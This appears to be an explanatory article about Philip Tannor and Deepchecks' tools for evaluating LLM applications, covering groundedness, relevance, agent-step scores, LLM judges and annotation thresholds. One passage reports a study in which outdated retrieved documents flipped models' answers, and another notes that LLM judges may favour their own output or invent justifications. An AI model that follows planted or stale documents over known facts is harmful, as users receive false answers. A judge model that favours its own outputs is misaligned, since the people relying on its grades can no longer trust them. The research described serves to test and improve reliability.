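# Philip Tannor on evaluating LLM applications and detecting hallucinations

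## Why Tannor says LLM applications need automated checks

Philip Tannor is a data scientist who co-founded Deepchecks, an Israeli company that makes software for testing artificial intelligence systems, and became its chief executive. He studied physics at the Hebrew University through Talpiot, an Israeli military excellence programme, then earned a master's degree in electrical engineering at Tel Aviv University with a thesis on machine learning. In January 2022, he and Shir Chorev, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, released an open-source library for testing conventional machine learning models. In June 2023 Deepchecks (2023) announced $14 million in seed funding, led by Alpha Wave Ventures. On 28 November 2023, according to its press release, the company launched a product for evaluating applications built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems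 behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The launch-tracking site hunted.space gives the same date for the product's launch on Product Hunt, a product directory.

### What there is to test

An LLM application, such as an assistant that answers customers' questions on a shop's website, is the whole product built around a language model. It includes the prompts (the written instructions the model receives), the data sources and the code, and a fault in any of them can lead to a bad answer.

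Many such applications use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, so that the model answers from supplied documents instead of relying on its training alone. Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2026), in *Deepchecks*, describe how it works. Developers first convert their documents into lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning, and store these in a database. When a user asks a question, the system fetches the passages that seem most relevant and gives them to the model along with the question. Tannor is one of the paper's fourteen authors, thirteen of whom list Deepchecks as their affiliation.

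RAG reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. A hallucination here is a statement in the output that the supplied passages contradict or do not support. Chorev answered a question in the Product Hunt launch thread for *Deepchecks LLM Evaluation* by naming two faults that the company commonly found in customers' RAG systems. Sometimes the model's answer was not based on the retrieved text, and sometimes the retrieved text had little to do with the question. These faults need different fixes, so a developer has to know which one caused a bad answer before correcting it.

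### One question, many right answers

Tests for conventional machine learning usually depend on each input having one right answer. For example, to test a classifier that sorts customers' emails into "billing", "delivery" and "returns", developers set aside some hand-labelled emails as a test set. Accuracy is the share of those emails on which the model's label matches the human one. *Deepchecks* (Chorev, Tannor and colleagues, 2022) presents the company's original library, whose checks cover predictive performance, data integrity and mismatches between data distributions, such as live emails that no longer resemble the training emails.

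Even this kind of testing is harder than testing ordinary software. Chorev told VentureBeat in June 2023 that machine learning has many components, frequent silent failures and no clear counterpart to code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. But a classifier's developers can at least count its mistakes.

With written answers the counting itself becomes difficult. Suppose a shoe shop accepts unworn shoes for 30 days after delivery, and gives refunds on full-price pairs but only store credit on sale pairs. A customer writes: "I bought these shoes in the sale two weeks ago and they don't fit. Can I send them back?" Any of these replies would do:

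- "Yes. You have 30 days from delivery to return unworn sale shoes, and you'll get store credit for them."
- "You can, provided you haven't worn them. We can't put the money back on your card because they were on sale, but we'll give you store credit."
- "Sorry they don't fit! If they're unworn, send them back and we'll give you store credit. Would you like a return label?"

A test that required an exact match with the first reply would fail the other two. Counting shared words is hardly better, because the second reply is correct but contains only 5 of the 19 words in the first. Replacing "store credit" with "a refund" in the first reply keeps 17 of the 19 words but makes the reply false. The altered reply is also a hallucination, since the shop's policy contradicts it.

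BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are three long-standing scores that compare a generated text with a reference text. Gerner and colleagues say these scores often fail to show whether an answer is factual or fits its context. Methods that compare meaning cope better with rewording, but they still need reference answers, which are often expensive to write and don't exist for a question a customer has just typed.

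Reference answers are still useful. Deepchecks added comparison with expected outputs in version 0.24 of its product, according to its *Release Notes*, and similarity to a good reference can sometimes suffice as a measure, according to the 2026 paper. But one stored string can't represent every correct reply. Developers outside the company had run into the same problem. Talk Python, a programming podcast, discussed Promptimize, a tool that replaces pass-or-fail tests of prompts with weighted and partial scores.

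Another complication is that a model can give different replies to the same question. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature. On a Heavybit podcast in June 2024, Chorev said she would probably set it to zero for a specific question about a specific text, but that even this does not guarantee the model will keep to the text.

### Tannor's argument in 2023

Tannor made a version of this case in the June 2023 funding announcement, before the LLM product existed. He argued that it makes little sense to deploy software without testing it systematically first, but that companies were doing this with machine learning. He proposed adding validation at every step, from research to live operation.

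In the November release from Deepchecks (2023), Tannor applied the idea to LLMs. He said companies were building "quick-and-dirty" prototypes extremely quickly by writing prompts for models that firms such as OpenAI offer over the internet. He said turning them into finished products was taking "a lot longer than initial expectations", largely because of difficulties with quality, consistency and adherence to policies. He believed the new software could help companies deliver such applications quickly and safely.

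A team could build an impressive demonstration in a week and still be unready to release a product months later, because a public product has to work on whatever people type, not just the handful of questions its makers try. Tannor's claim that better measurement would shorten this delay needs more support. Evaluation software finds bad answers, and somebody then has to rewrite the prompt, clean up the documents or change the model. The software can help the team find faults and re-check after each repair faster, but if the repairs themselves cause most of the delay, it will save less time than Tannor hoped.

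The case for automation is most convincing for re-checking, which can be a large job on its own. If a team compares versions of its application on a fixed set of 200 questions, called an evaluation set, then three candidate prompts, two models and two ways of retrieving documents make twelve versions and 2,400 answers. At a minute per answer, one person would need 40 hours to read them all, and would have to start again after the next round of changes. According to Deepchecks' home page, *Evaluate AI Progress with Know Your Agent*, human quality assurance is slow and inconsistent because judging an output often takes expertise, context and repeated review. The size of this workload doesn't show whether software can judge the answers well enough.

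On 12 December 2023, two weeks after the launch, Tannor gave a webinar entitled "GPT on a Leash". The notice for it, Data Phoenix's *GPT on a Leash*, omits the year, but Data Phoenix, the organiser, announced the live broadcast on its Telegram channel shortly before issue 20 of its 2023 digest. The unsigned notice lists two difficulties peculiar to LLM applications: the absence of "one correct answer" and outside constraints, such as topics that the application should not discuss.

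An answer can be true and still break a constraint of this second kind. The shop's assistant might answer the question about shoes correctly and then offer an opinion on whether the customer could sue. Even if that opinion is accurate, the shop would not want it to appear, though a legal advice service might. A test for such faults therefore has to use rules the company writes for itself, which no public benchmark can supply.

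### What Deepchecks launched

The company's launch statement, apart from its quotation from Tannor, describes a design that follows fairly directly from these difficulties. The product scores both quality (accuracy, relevance and usefulness) and safety (bias, toxic language and leaks of personal information). An application can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, an assistant that refuses every question leaks no personal information but is useless.

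The statement recommends comparing versions on "golden sets", which are evaluation sets that people have curated. Because the inputs stay fixed, a change in score reflects a change in the application or the model's randomness, not a change in what users asked. But a golden set goes out of date. If the shop starts selling bags and the set only has questions about shoes, scores can stay high even if the application answers questions about bags badly.

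Deepchecks also expected people other than engineers to use the product, including data curators, product managers and business analysts. This is a sensible response to the problem of many right answers. In the example above, the person who can tell a good reply from a bad one runs the returns desk and may never have written code. Deepchecks did not say in its launch statement how much of the grading people should do themselves and how much they should leave to models. When a Product Hunt user asked Tannor at the time how automated testing of LLM applications would develop, he imagined a process that runs suites of tests whenever the software changes, as programmers already do with GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests automatically. He added that some of the tests might have to confirm that people had done certain annotations by hand.

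The statement calls for a different evaluation strategy in each of three phases of an application's life, but it gives little detail about how the strategies differ. The 2026 paper gives some. During development, teams compare two versions by their overall scores or by their answers to a single question, and can see, for example, whether a new retrieval model finds more relevant passages. In production, users ask new questions for which nobody has written reference answers, so the software tracks scores that don't need them. Gerner and colleagues suggest that a rise in the share of questions the application avoids answering probably means users have begun asking about different things. Staging, the trial with a limited group before general release, comes between these two phases, and the paper does not discuss it separately.

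### The evidence for the delay

Tannor based his claim about delays on "what we've been seeing in the market". He gave no number of companies, no planned or actual launch dates and no breakdown of causes. Chorev's post on Product Hunt suggests where this observation came from. After Deepchecks released a package for testing language-processing models in June 2023, an "incredible amount" of its feedback calls turned into requests for help with evaluating LLM applications. The company built a prototype, showed it to various firms and decided to continue.

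That is decent evidence of demand but weak evidence of how common or how long the delays were, because people who take a call with a testing company are more likely than others to have a testing problem. Deepchecks had also been careless with figures before. In its June announcement, the company claimed, without citing a source, that only half of machine learning models reach production.

Other companies were describing the same gap. On 9 November 2023 DataRobot (2023), a larger vendor of AI software, announced features to close what it termed the "generative AI confidence gap" and take projects from prototype to production. This is limited support for Tannor's view, because DataRobot had the same commercial reason as Deepchecks to believe in the gap. Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research with no such stake, was less enthusiastic about Deepchecks' earlier product. In SiliconANGLE's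 *Deepchecks raises $14M to validate machine learning models continuously* (2023), he said that the market was very crowded and that tools for testing and monitoring models were already widely available, though he thought the automated tests might interest some users.

A forum post, *הערכת תגובות ל-LLM* (roughly, "Evaluating LLM responses"), quotes Michelle Pokrass of OpenAI as having seen "tons of developers not using evals at all" and relying on "vibes" when they changed live products. Evals are tests of the kind Deepchecks sells. Her remark fits Tannor's June 2023 complaint that people deploy systems without testing them. It fits less well with his November claim, since developers who release changes on a hunch are evidently not waiting for quality problems to be fixed. Both of Tannor's claims can be true of different companies, since some may hold back a product that others would release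 untested.

An observation from 2023 also cannot establish what teams faced in 2025 or 2026, because the models had improved a great deal by then. To test the claim for those years, researchers would have to survey teams about when they had planned to launch, when they did launch and what caused any difference. Counting abandoned projects would be a poor substitute, because companies also drop projects over cost or because they lack a business case. Tannor's evidence makes it plausible that quality problems delayed some LLM applications, but it is not enough to estimate how many were delayed or for how long.

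### The sale to Check Point

On 19 May 2026 Check Point (2026), an Israeli cybersecurity company best known for firewalls, announced that it had agreed to acquire Deepchecks' team and intellectual property. It wanted them for a new platform on which AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks) write firewall rules and diagnose network faults. Ofir Korzenyak, a Check Point vice president, said that any system of several agents needs an evaluation layer to continuously measure and improve it. Check Point had good reason to want such checks, because an agent that misreads a firewall policy can do more damage than a chatbot that misstates a returns policy.

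The companies did not disclose the terms. CTech's *Check Point acquires Israeli AI startup Deepchecks’ team and technology* (2026) reported that industry sources estimated the price at between 10 and 20 million dollars. Deepchecks had raised 14 million, so at the lower end of that range Check Point would be paying less than investors had put in.

Check Point did not say in its announcement what would happen to Deepchecks' existing customers, and did not name Tannor. In August 2026 the Deepchecks home page still advertised the evaluation product, under a banner about "joining forces with Check Point". Deepchecks' profile page, *Philip Tannor*, had the same banner and still listed him as co-founder and chief executive.

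## What groundedness and relevance measure, and what they miss

If the shoe shop's assistant wrongly promises a refund on a sale pair, an overall score of 2 out of 5 would not show whether the search or the model caused the error. Deepchecks therefore divides quality into separate "properties", each a single score or label for one interaction with the application.

Gerner and colleagues, including Tannor, explain in their paper that scoring each property separately makes errors easier to trace. Their three main properties for a RAG application are the relevance of the retrieved text to the question, the groundedness of the answer in that text, and the completeness of the answer. Safety checks run alongside them. The product also gives each interaction an overall label. The label is negative if any property fails, regardless of the other scores, and positive only if all the scores are high.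 Anything in between is labeled "unknown".

The detailed definitions come from Deepchecks' documentation, which carries no author's name, and not from Tannor personally.

### Groundedness

Deepchecks' *Built-in Properties* calls groundedness "Grounded in Context", a score from 0 (not grounded) to 1 (fully grounded). The software checks whether each factual statement in the output must be true if the context is true. The context consists of the user's input, the retrieved text, the full prompt and the chat history. One significant unsupported detail often produces a low score.

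Deepchecks illustrates the scale with three questions about Michael Jordan. For each one, the application retrieved the same sentence: "Michael Jordan (1963) is an American former professional basketball player and businessman."

| Answer | Groundedness |
|---|---|
| He was born in 1963. | 0.99 |
| Michael Jeffrey Jordan was born in 1963. | 0.76 |
| He won many NBA championships with the Cleveland Cavaliers. | 0.07 |

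The middle answer is true, since Jordan's full name is Michael Jeffrey Jordan, but it scores lower because "Jeffrey" isn't in the retrieved sentence. The last answer is false, because Jordan won his championships with the Chicago Bulls. But by Deepchecks' definition, an answer that correctly named the Bulls should also score badly, because the retrieved sentence doesn't mention championships.

This strictness makes sense for a returns policy, since anything the model learned about returns in training probably comes from another shop. It is less helpful when the extra detail is correct and harmless. Gerner and colleagues say customers can set their own thresholds, so a score of 0.76 might pass at one company and fail at another.

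Side details in an answer can change how systems compare. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents use records of past conversations, reports that the source material supported every checkable claim in 77.7% of answers from a system called QEMem and 62.2% of answers from another called NEMORI. For core claims alone, the figures were 79.3% and 76.7%, which suggests that much of the gap came from additional explanation.

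A low score can also result from incomplete records. Suppose developers prompt a model to end each answer with references to further reading, and upload the question and the retrieved text to Deepchecks but not the prompt. Deepchecks warns that its software may then classify the references as hallucinations, even though the model followed its instructions.

This broad definition of context also carries the opposite risk. If a customer writes "since you refund sale shoes", an answer that repeats this false claim has some support in the input, and one that repeats the assistant's own earlier mistake has support in the chat history. Read literally, the definition gives the shop's policy no more weight than the customer's claim or the assistant's mistake.

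### Relevance

Relevance compares the output with the user's input and does not use the retrieved text. According to Deepchecks' *Quality & Accuracy Properties*, the software passes the input and output to a model trained on QNLI, which returns a score from 0 to 1. QNLI is a public dataset of questions paired with sentences, and the task is to decide whether each sentence contains the answer to its question.

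Deepchecks illustrates relevance with the question "What is the color of the sky?" The answers "The sky is blue" and "The sky is red" both score 0.99. "The sky is pretty" scores 0 because it doesn't name a colour, although it is about the sky and usually true. A high relevance score therefore means that the output gives the kind of answer the question called for, but it is not evidence that the answer is true.

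The false promise of a refund would probably score well on relevance too, because it responds directly to the customer's question. Only the groundedness check compares the promise with the policy, so a developer needs both scores.

Deepchecks describes relevance as useful mainly for question answering, which fits the training data. A request such as "Write a polite reminder to a supplier" isn't a question, and no single sentence could contain its answer.

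### Grounded answers that are false

An answer can also be faithful to a source that is wrong. Suppose the shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30 but left the old page in its database. If the assistant retrieves that page and tells the customer she has 60 days, the answer is false even though it is grounded and relevant.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often outdated documents mislead models. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy from dated official sources, then looked for cases where a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly when given the old document. Outdated documents flipped 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the researchers told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

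For applications with low groundedness, Deepchecks recommends instructing the model to base its answer strictly on the supplied information, and to decline if the information is missing. That should reduce invention, but a similar instruction roughly doubled the harm from stale documents in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment. A team that follows the advice therefore has more reason to keep its documents current. Re-ranking the retrieved documents to favour recent ones cut the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates on the documents were accurate.

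An answer that accurately reports an unreliable source would pass a groundedness check. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants with web search on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. About 2% of the rated sources that GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited had low credibility, but 14% of chats with GPT-4o and 15% of chats with GPT-5 included disinformation sources. The risk is smaller for a shop that writes all its own documents than for an application that searches the open web.

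### Refusals, completeness and length

Refusing to answer avoids hallucination but may fail the user, so Deepchecks tracks refusals with a property called Avoidance, which sorts them by reason. It labels "Based on the provided documents, there is no information regarding your issue" as missing knowledge, "It is against my policy to answer that" as policy, and "I cannot answer that question" as other. It gives technical errors their own label and labels all other responses valid.

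Avoidance replaced an older property that gave only the probability of a refusal. In Deepchecks' own test, the older model separated 193 refusals from 193 answers almost perfectly. But developers couldn't tell from a probability why the application had refused.

Even with a reason attached, someone has to decide whether the refusal was right. If the shop has no policy on shoes bought abroad, the assistant should say so. If the policy exists but the search missed it, the assistant behaved properly and the search needs fixing. Deepchecks also describes an assistant whose prompt restricts it to gardening and which keeps refusing questions about appliances after its makers have added appliances to its scope. A mostly evasive answer can also be classed as valid, because that category includes any output that offers other information or asks for clarification.

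Completeness, scored from 1 to 5, measures whether the output deals with every part of the request, so that the user doesn't have to ask again. "Yes, you can send them back" is a grounded and relevant reply to the customer with the sale shoes, but she would still have to ask about the money. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, 77.7% of QEMem's answers were fully grounded, and 73.2% were both fully grounded and correct. A fully grounded answer can be incorrect because it leaves out some of the items the question asked for.

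For summaries, Deepchecks measures coverage, the share of the source's main topics that the summary keeps. In one example, a summary of a short passage on the Renaissance scores 0.7 because it mentions Italy, the dates and the revival of classical learning but omits science and technology. A summary could reach full coverage by copying the source, so Deepchecks recommends also checking a conciseness score.

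The right balance and the choice of main topics both depend on the reader. In another example, "The young man lives in the mountains and reads books" scores only 0.3 as a summary of two sentences, partly because it omits that he is bright and lives in a wooden cabin. Many readers wouldn't miss either detail. Pushing for fuller answers can also reduce groundedness, because the context might not support the added claims.

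### The RAG triad

TruEra divided quality in this way before Deepchecks did. It introduced the "RAG triad" through its open-source project TruLens in July 2023, four months before Deepchecks launched its LLM product. The data company Snowflake later bought TruEra, and its *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* sets out the three metrics. Each compares two of three texts: the question, the retrieved context and the answer.

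| What the developer wants to know | RAG triad | Deepchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Did the search find useful text? | Context relevance | Retrieval relevance |
| Does that text support the answer? | Groundedness | Grounded in Context |
| Does the answer address the question? | Answer relevance | Relevance and completeness |
| Did the model refuse? | Full marks for groundedness, zero for answer relevance | Avoidance |

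The two faults Chorev reported in customers' RAG systems correspond to the first two rows. Gerner and colleagues acknowledge that several popular frameworks are also built on their core properties, so Deepchecks' claim to be different depends on how accurately it measures them.

Snowflake also distinguishes relevance from truth, noting that an incorrect answer can score as perfectly relevant. But its instructions to the LLM judge are not quite consistent with this, because they require a zero for any response that is "confidently FALSE". A judge may well know that the sky isn't red, but it can't tell from the question alone how one shop treats sale shoes. Snowflake's benchmark for answer relevance doesn't show how judges score false answers to the question asked, because its irrelevant examples were answers to other questions.

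The triad also misses errors caused by stale documents. According to TruLens' *The RAG Triad*, satisfactory scores on all three metrics verify that an application is hallucination-free only "up to the limit of its knowledge base".

According to Deepchecks' *Retrieval Use-Case Properties*, a language model labels each retrieved document Platinum if it contains everything needed for a full answer, Gold if it contains only part, and Irrelevant if it contains none. Retrieval precision is the share of documents labelled Platinum or Gold. It can be perfect even when a full answer is impossible, for example if three Gold documents all give the 30-day limit and none mentions store credit. To address this, a later edition of Deepchecks' *Built-in Properties* includes a retrieval coverage score, which measures whether the documents contain all the necessary information.

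### From answers to agents

An agent can fail in more places than a RAG application because it works through many steps and calls tools, such as a web search. Deepchecks published "The Agentic Evaluation Cookbook" under Tannor's name on 29 October 2025, according to Plushcap, a site that lists technology companies' blog posts. Plushcap's summary describes a guide to recording and scoring each step of a system built with CrewAI, a toolkit for making agents. A second post under Tannor's name, "Know Your Agent", followed on 24 February 2026.

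Know Your Agent is also the name of the company's testing suite. As Deepchecks' *Know Your Agent* describes it, the suite can generate up to 50 test inputs at a time, run the agent on them, score every step and group the failures by type. Deepchecks' *Agent Use-Case Properties* defines six properties for the steps, all on a scale from 1 to 5:

- **Plan Efficiency:** whether the agent made a good plan, carried it out and adapted it when necessary.
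- **Tool Coverage:** whether the tools' results together contain enough to meet the goal.
- **Tool Completeness:** whether one tool's output did what the agent needed.
- **Tool Abuse:** whether the agent used its tools without pointless repetition. Despite the name, a high score is good. Deepchecks' example of a low one is an agent that tried to scroll down a page three times and got the same type of error each time.
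- **Instruction Following:** whether the output obeys the prompt, including its rules on format.
- **Reasoning Integrity:** whether the model understood the task and reasoned consistently within a single step. A model that copied only the first of several advertising campaigns scored 3.

The red-sky problem can recur here. Deepchecks gives full marks for Tool Completeness to a reply that states a dollar-to-euro rate of 0.9132 for the requested date. A wrong rate in the same format would look just as complete to a grader that had no other source for the rate.

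Two Deepchecks demonstrations show what separate scores can add. *Your AI Agent Is Failing*, a blog post from April 2026, examines 44 sessions with an academic research assistant that scored 16% overall. Its web search tool scored 99%, but the agent using the tool scored 24%, in some cases because it ran one broad search and stopped. In *Analyze Performance*, a content-writing system scored 45% overall, and 77% of its tool calls returned errors. The overall scores alone would not have revealed that the research assistant needed better search instructions and the content-writing system needed working tool calls. Deepchecks produced these scores on its own examples, and the blog post doesn't report whether repairing the search agent raised the research assistant's overall score.

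Scoring each step separately can miss a failure of the whole session. In several of the research assistant's sessions, the steps scored well but the user never got what they had asked for. Deepchecks caught this with Intent Fulfillment, a property scored on the entire conversation.

The blog post also gives a 36% success rate for an agent with 20 steps, each 95% accurate. This figure is correct if the steps fail independently and any failure ruins the result. Real agents can do better when they notice a failed search and try another.

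In October 2025, Snowflake researchers proposed five metrics for agents in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025): goal fulfilment, logical consistency, execution efficiency, plan quality and plan adherence. They score the quality of a plan separately from whether the agent followed it, while Deepchecks' Plan Efficiency combines the two. A low Plan Efficiency score could therefore mean a bad plan or a good plan that the agent ignored, and the developer has to read the explanation beside the score to find out which.

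## Who should grade the output: people, LLM judges or small models

The explanation that comes with a score is only as reliable as the grader that produced it. The grader can be a person, a language model prompted to mark the output, or a smaller model trained for a single check. Deepchecks uses all three for different jobs.

### People

The person who runs the returns desk knows the shop's policy and which mistakes matter. They know that wrongly promising a refund costs the shop money, while leaving out a greeting does no harm. Somebody has to make that judgement before software can apply it, so developers usually test automatic graders against human labels.

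The main drawback is time. In Heavybit's *Ep. #71, Evaluating LLM-based Apps with Shir Chorev of Deepchecks*, a June 2024 podcast, Chorev said that labelling one sample often takes a few minutes, which makes it hard to check hundreds of answers across several versions. At three minutes each, the 2,400 answers in the earlier example would take 120 hours instead of 40. AI4RA, a project hosted by the University of Idaho, points out that experts are also hard to find and expensive.

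People disagree with one another, too. One reviewer may pass "Yes, you can send them back" while another fails it for leaving out the store credit, and no automatic grader can agree with both. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, annotated the same dataset several times to find out whether disagreements between people come mainly from the individual examples, the choice of annotators or how the task is formulated. The remedy depends on the cause, since clearer instructions would settle the argument about store credit, but probably not one about whether a joke in a reply is charming or unprofessional.

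### LLM judges

An LLM judge can grade an answer that nobody anticipated, using criteria written in ordinary language. A developer can change the criteria by editing the prompt instead of collecting new training data. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a guide based on two dozen papers, calls judges a promising alternative because human review and specially trained evaluators both take a lot of effort and good labelled data.

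Another weakness of LLM judges is that small changes to the prompt can change their assessments. AI4RA says that asking a model to "be a tough critic" instead of to "give your assessment" can turn empty praise into useful feedback. If a team rewrites its judge's prompt between two versions of an application, it can't tell whether the application improved or the grading became more lenient unless it grades both versions again with the same prompt.

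LLM judges can also favour their own output. Puneet Anand of AIMon, a company that sells evaluation tools, advises against using the same model to write answers and grade them. Using another company's model as the judge should help, but that model may have learned similar preferences. Cloud Security Alliance's *Using an LLM as a Judge* (2025) warns that models trained on human feedback can prefer safe-sounding answers to the ones users actually want. It adds that a judge may invent criteria, or justify a score with reasoning that sounds logical but has no basis in the text. Developers should check the judge's explanation against the answer before acting on it.

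### How often judges agree with people

Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If people mark 90% of answers as good, a judge that marks every answer as good agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The undiscriminating judge scores 0 on this measure, and a perfect one scores 1.

Snowflake tested its TruLens judges, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, against labelled public datasets. For groundedness it used 11,000 examples from LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of claims that people had checked against sources. People had labelled 78% of the claims the judge passed as supported (its precision), and the judge passed 85% of all the supported claims (its recall). Kappa, which measures agreement with the human labels after correcting for chance, was 0.54.

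The judges made different mistakes on the other two metrics. When grading search results, the judge found 87% of the relevant passages, but about half of those it called relevant were not. A team that relied on it would overrate its search. When grading whether answers were relevant, the judge was almost always right to pass an answer, but it rejected about a third of the answers it should have passed, so a team that relied on it would waste time fixing good answers.

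Specialist subjects seem to be harder for LLM judges. According to Splunk's *How to Set Up Evals with LLM-as-Judge*, researchers at Notre Dame and Purdue found that off-the-shelf judges agreed with domain experts only 64–68% of the time on tasks requiring expert knowledge. Guessing would have achieved 50% if the task was to pick the better of two answers. Splunk attributes the result to missing domain context and recommends building judges around each application's own criteria, so what it calls a ceiling applies only to generic judges.

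hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide by a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies, sets out a way to build a judge for a particular application. An expert labels some outputs, the team compares the judge's labels with the expert's, and it revises the prompt until they agree well enough. The guide also criticises uncalibrated scales such as 1 to 5. Deepchecks uses that scale for many of the properties that LLMs grade, so its customers have to decide for themselves whether a 3 is a pass.

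### Small trained models

Chorev told Heavybit that asking GPT to judge outputs was better than doing nothing and a good way to start, but not necessarily accurate. She also agreed that it was expensive, because every call to the application's model leads to another call with all the same data. To check groundedness, Deepchecks used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which she said was because of scale, cost and performance.

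A small model that a company runs itself is also easier to keep unchanged. An outside provider may update or withdraw the LLM behind a judge, which makes scores from before and after the change hard to compare. Some checks don't need a model. Chorev's example was a property that searches a customer-facing reply for "ChatGPT" or "OpenAI", to catch cases where the assistant identifies itself as another company's product.

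Snowflake's benchmark included Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to check claims against sources, and a second GPT-4o judge from the open-source library MLflow.

| Groundedness grader | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruLens judge (GPT-4o) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| MLflow judge (GPT-4o) | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

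F1 combines precision and recall in one number. Snowflake emphasised that its judge beat the small model on the first three measures, but the small model was slightly ahead on kappa. The gap between the two GPT-4o judges was larger than the gap between the better judge and the small model, which suggests that a judge's design can matter as much as the choice between a judge and a small model. GPT-4o is old by 2026, so a judge built on a current model might do better.

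The small model can check a claim against a source, but it can't check whether a reply was polite or answered every part of a question. To add those checks, a team would need new labelled examples and another round of training.

### Tannor's position

Tannor's public comments favour a mix of graders. The automated test suites he imagined on Product Hunt also allowed for manual annotation. When another user congratulated the company on mastering the analysis of AI applications, Tannor replied that he was "not sure if we mastered it", but that it was a big step.

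Tannor's later view comes from his blog post *Using LMMs to Evaluate an LLM’s Performance*, which Plushcap dates to 22 December 2025. According to Plushcap's summary, he describes LLM judges as efficient, scalable and in high agreement with people, and lists bias, transparency and the grading of long conversations as unsolved problems. The summary includes no agreement figures.

The post on judges is weaker evidence of Tannor's own opinion than his Product Hunt comments. His Deepchecks profile page credits him with 15 posts, but Plushcap listed at least five of them under other names, four under "Deepchecks Team" and one under David Arakelyan. Plushcap did list the post on judges under Tannor's name.

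The company's unsigned material is more critical of LLM judges. On its home page, Deepchecks argues that approaches centred on LLM judges may support early experiments but don't meet production requirements. On the same page, it advertises that customers can "create LLM judges within minutes". In its documentation, the company claims that its built-in models outperform well-known alternatives, including LLM judges, on real-world data, but it gives no figures alongside the claim.

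According to that documentation, Deepchecks also relies on LLM calls to score completeness, coverage, instruction fulfilment and similarity to an expected output. To score similarity, several LLM judges break the output and the reference answer into separate statements. They check how many of the output's statements match the reference and how many of the reference's statements appear in the output. The software then combines their verdicts into a score from 1 to 5.

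In practice, Deepchecks uses small models to check groundedness and LLMs for many of the more open-ended questions. *What is LLM as a Judge?*, an unsigned Deepchecks post from September 2025, fits this practice better than the company's home page does. According to Plushcap's summary, it lists scale and consistency as strengths of LLM judges, and prompt dependence, bias and poor reproducibility as difficulties. The company's objection to LLM judges makes sense if it is an objection to using one on its own, which is also compatible with what Tannor has written.

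### From scores to labels

Deepchecks calls the overall label on each interaction an estimated annotation when software assigns it by applying rules to the scores. Deepchecks' *Auto Annotation Design* and Deepchecks' *Configuring Auto Annotation in the UI* describe the process:

1. The software calculates the properties of each output.
2. It goes through a list of rules from top to bottom, and the first rule that matches decides the label. Deepchecks suggests starting with "good" for an output that matches a reference answer, then "bad" if any key property is below its threshold, then "unknown" for borderline scores and refusals. Outputs that remain are "good".
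3. An expert labels roughly 50 outputs, balanced between good and bad, with at least three examples of each fault the team wants to detect.
4. The team compares the two sets of labels. If the software passed answers that the expert rejected, a threshold is too lenient or a property is missing. If it failed answers that the expert approved, a threshold may be too strict.
5. The team adjusts the rules and recalculates the labels for every version it wants to compare.

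According to Deepchecks' *Automatic Annotations*, a human label overrides an estimated one. The company therefore recommends storing the expert's labels separately for step 4, so the estimates remain visible for comparison.

Rules can also copy old labels. A sample configuration in Deepchecks' *The Configuration YAML* gives a new output the label of an earlier answer to the same input if their similarity is at least 0.9. This saves work when a new version repeats an old answer almost word for word. But if the similarity score mainly reflects wording, a reply that promises "a refund" could get the good label of one that offered "store credit".

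### An example with 1,000 answers

Suppose the shoe shop's assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which an expert would call 900 good and 100 bad. One rule marks an answer bad if its groundedness is below a threshold, and good otherwise. Reviewers spend three minutes on each answer marked bad. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Threshold | Bad answers caught | Bad answers passed | Good answers marked bad | Share labelled good | Review time |
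|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 75 | 5 | 97% | 1.5 hours |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 88% | 6 hours |
| 0.8 | 95 | 5 | 305 | 60% | 20 hours |

A threshold of 0.1, which Deepchecks' sample rule also uses for groundedness, lets three-quarters of the bad answers through, so reviewers have little to do. A threshold of 0.8 lets almost none through, but reviewers spend most of their 20 hours reading good answers.

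An early version of the product used the share labelled good as the main score on the dashboard, according to Deepchecks' *Advanced Features*. At 0.5 the share is 88%, close to the true 90%, even though the software has mislabelled 60 answers, because the 20 bad answers it passed partly offset the 40 good ones it failed. A share close to the true one is therefore poor evidence that the individual labels are right.

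Deepchecks' *Threshold Detection* offers a compromise in which people review only the answers that score between two thresholds. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, reviewers would read 90 answers in four and a half hours and find 55 bad ones, but 20 other bad ones would still pass. Raising the upper threshold to 0.8 would cut that 20 to 5, but reviewers would have to read 370 answers.

The expert's 50 labels give only a rough estimate of these error rates. If 25 of the 50 answers are bad and the software passes 5 of those, the best estimate is that it passes 20% of bad answers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 39%. A balanced sample also makes the reviewers' job look easier than it will be, because bad answers are rarer in live use. With a threshold of 0.5, about 20 of the 21 answers marked bad in the sample would really be bad, compared with only 80 of the 120 marked bad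 among the 1,000 live answers.

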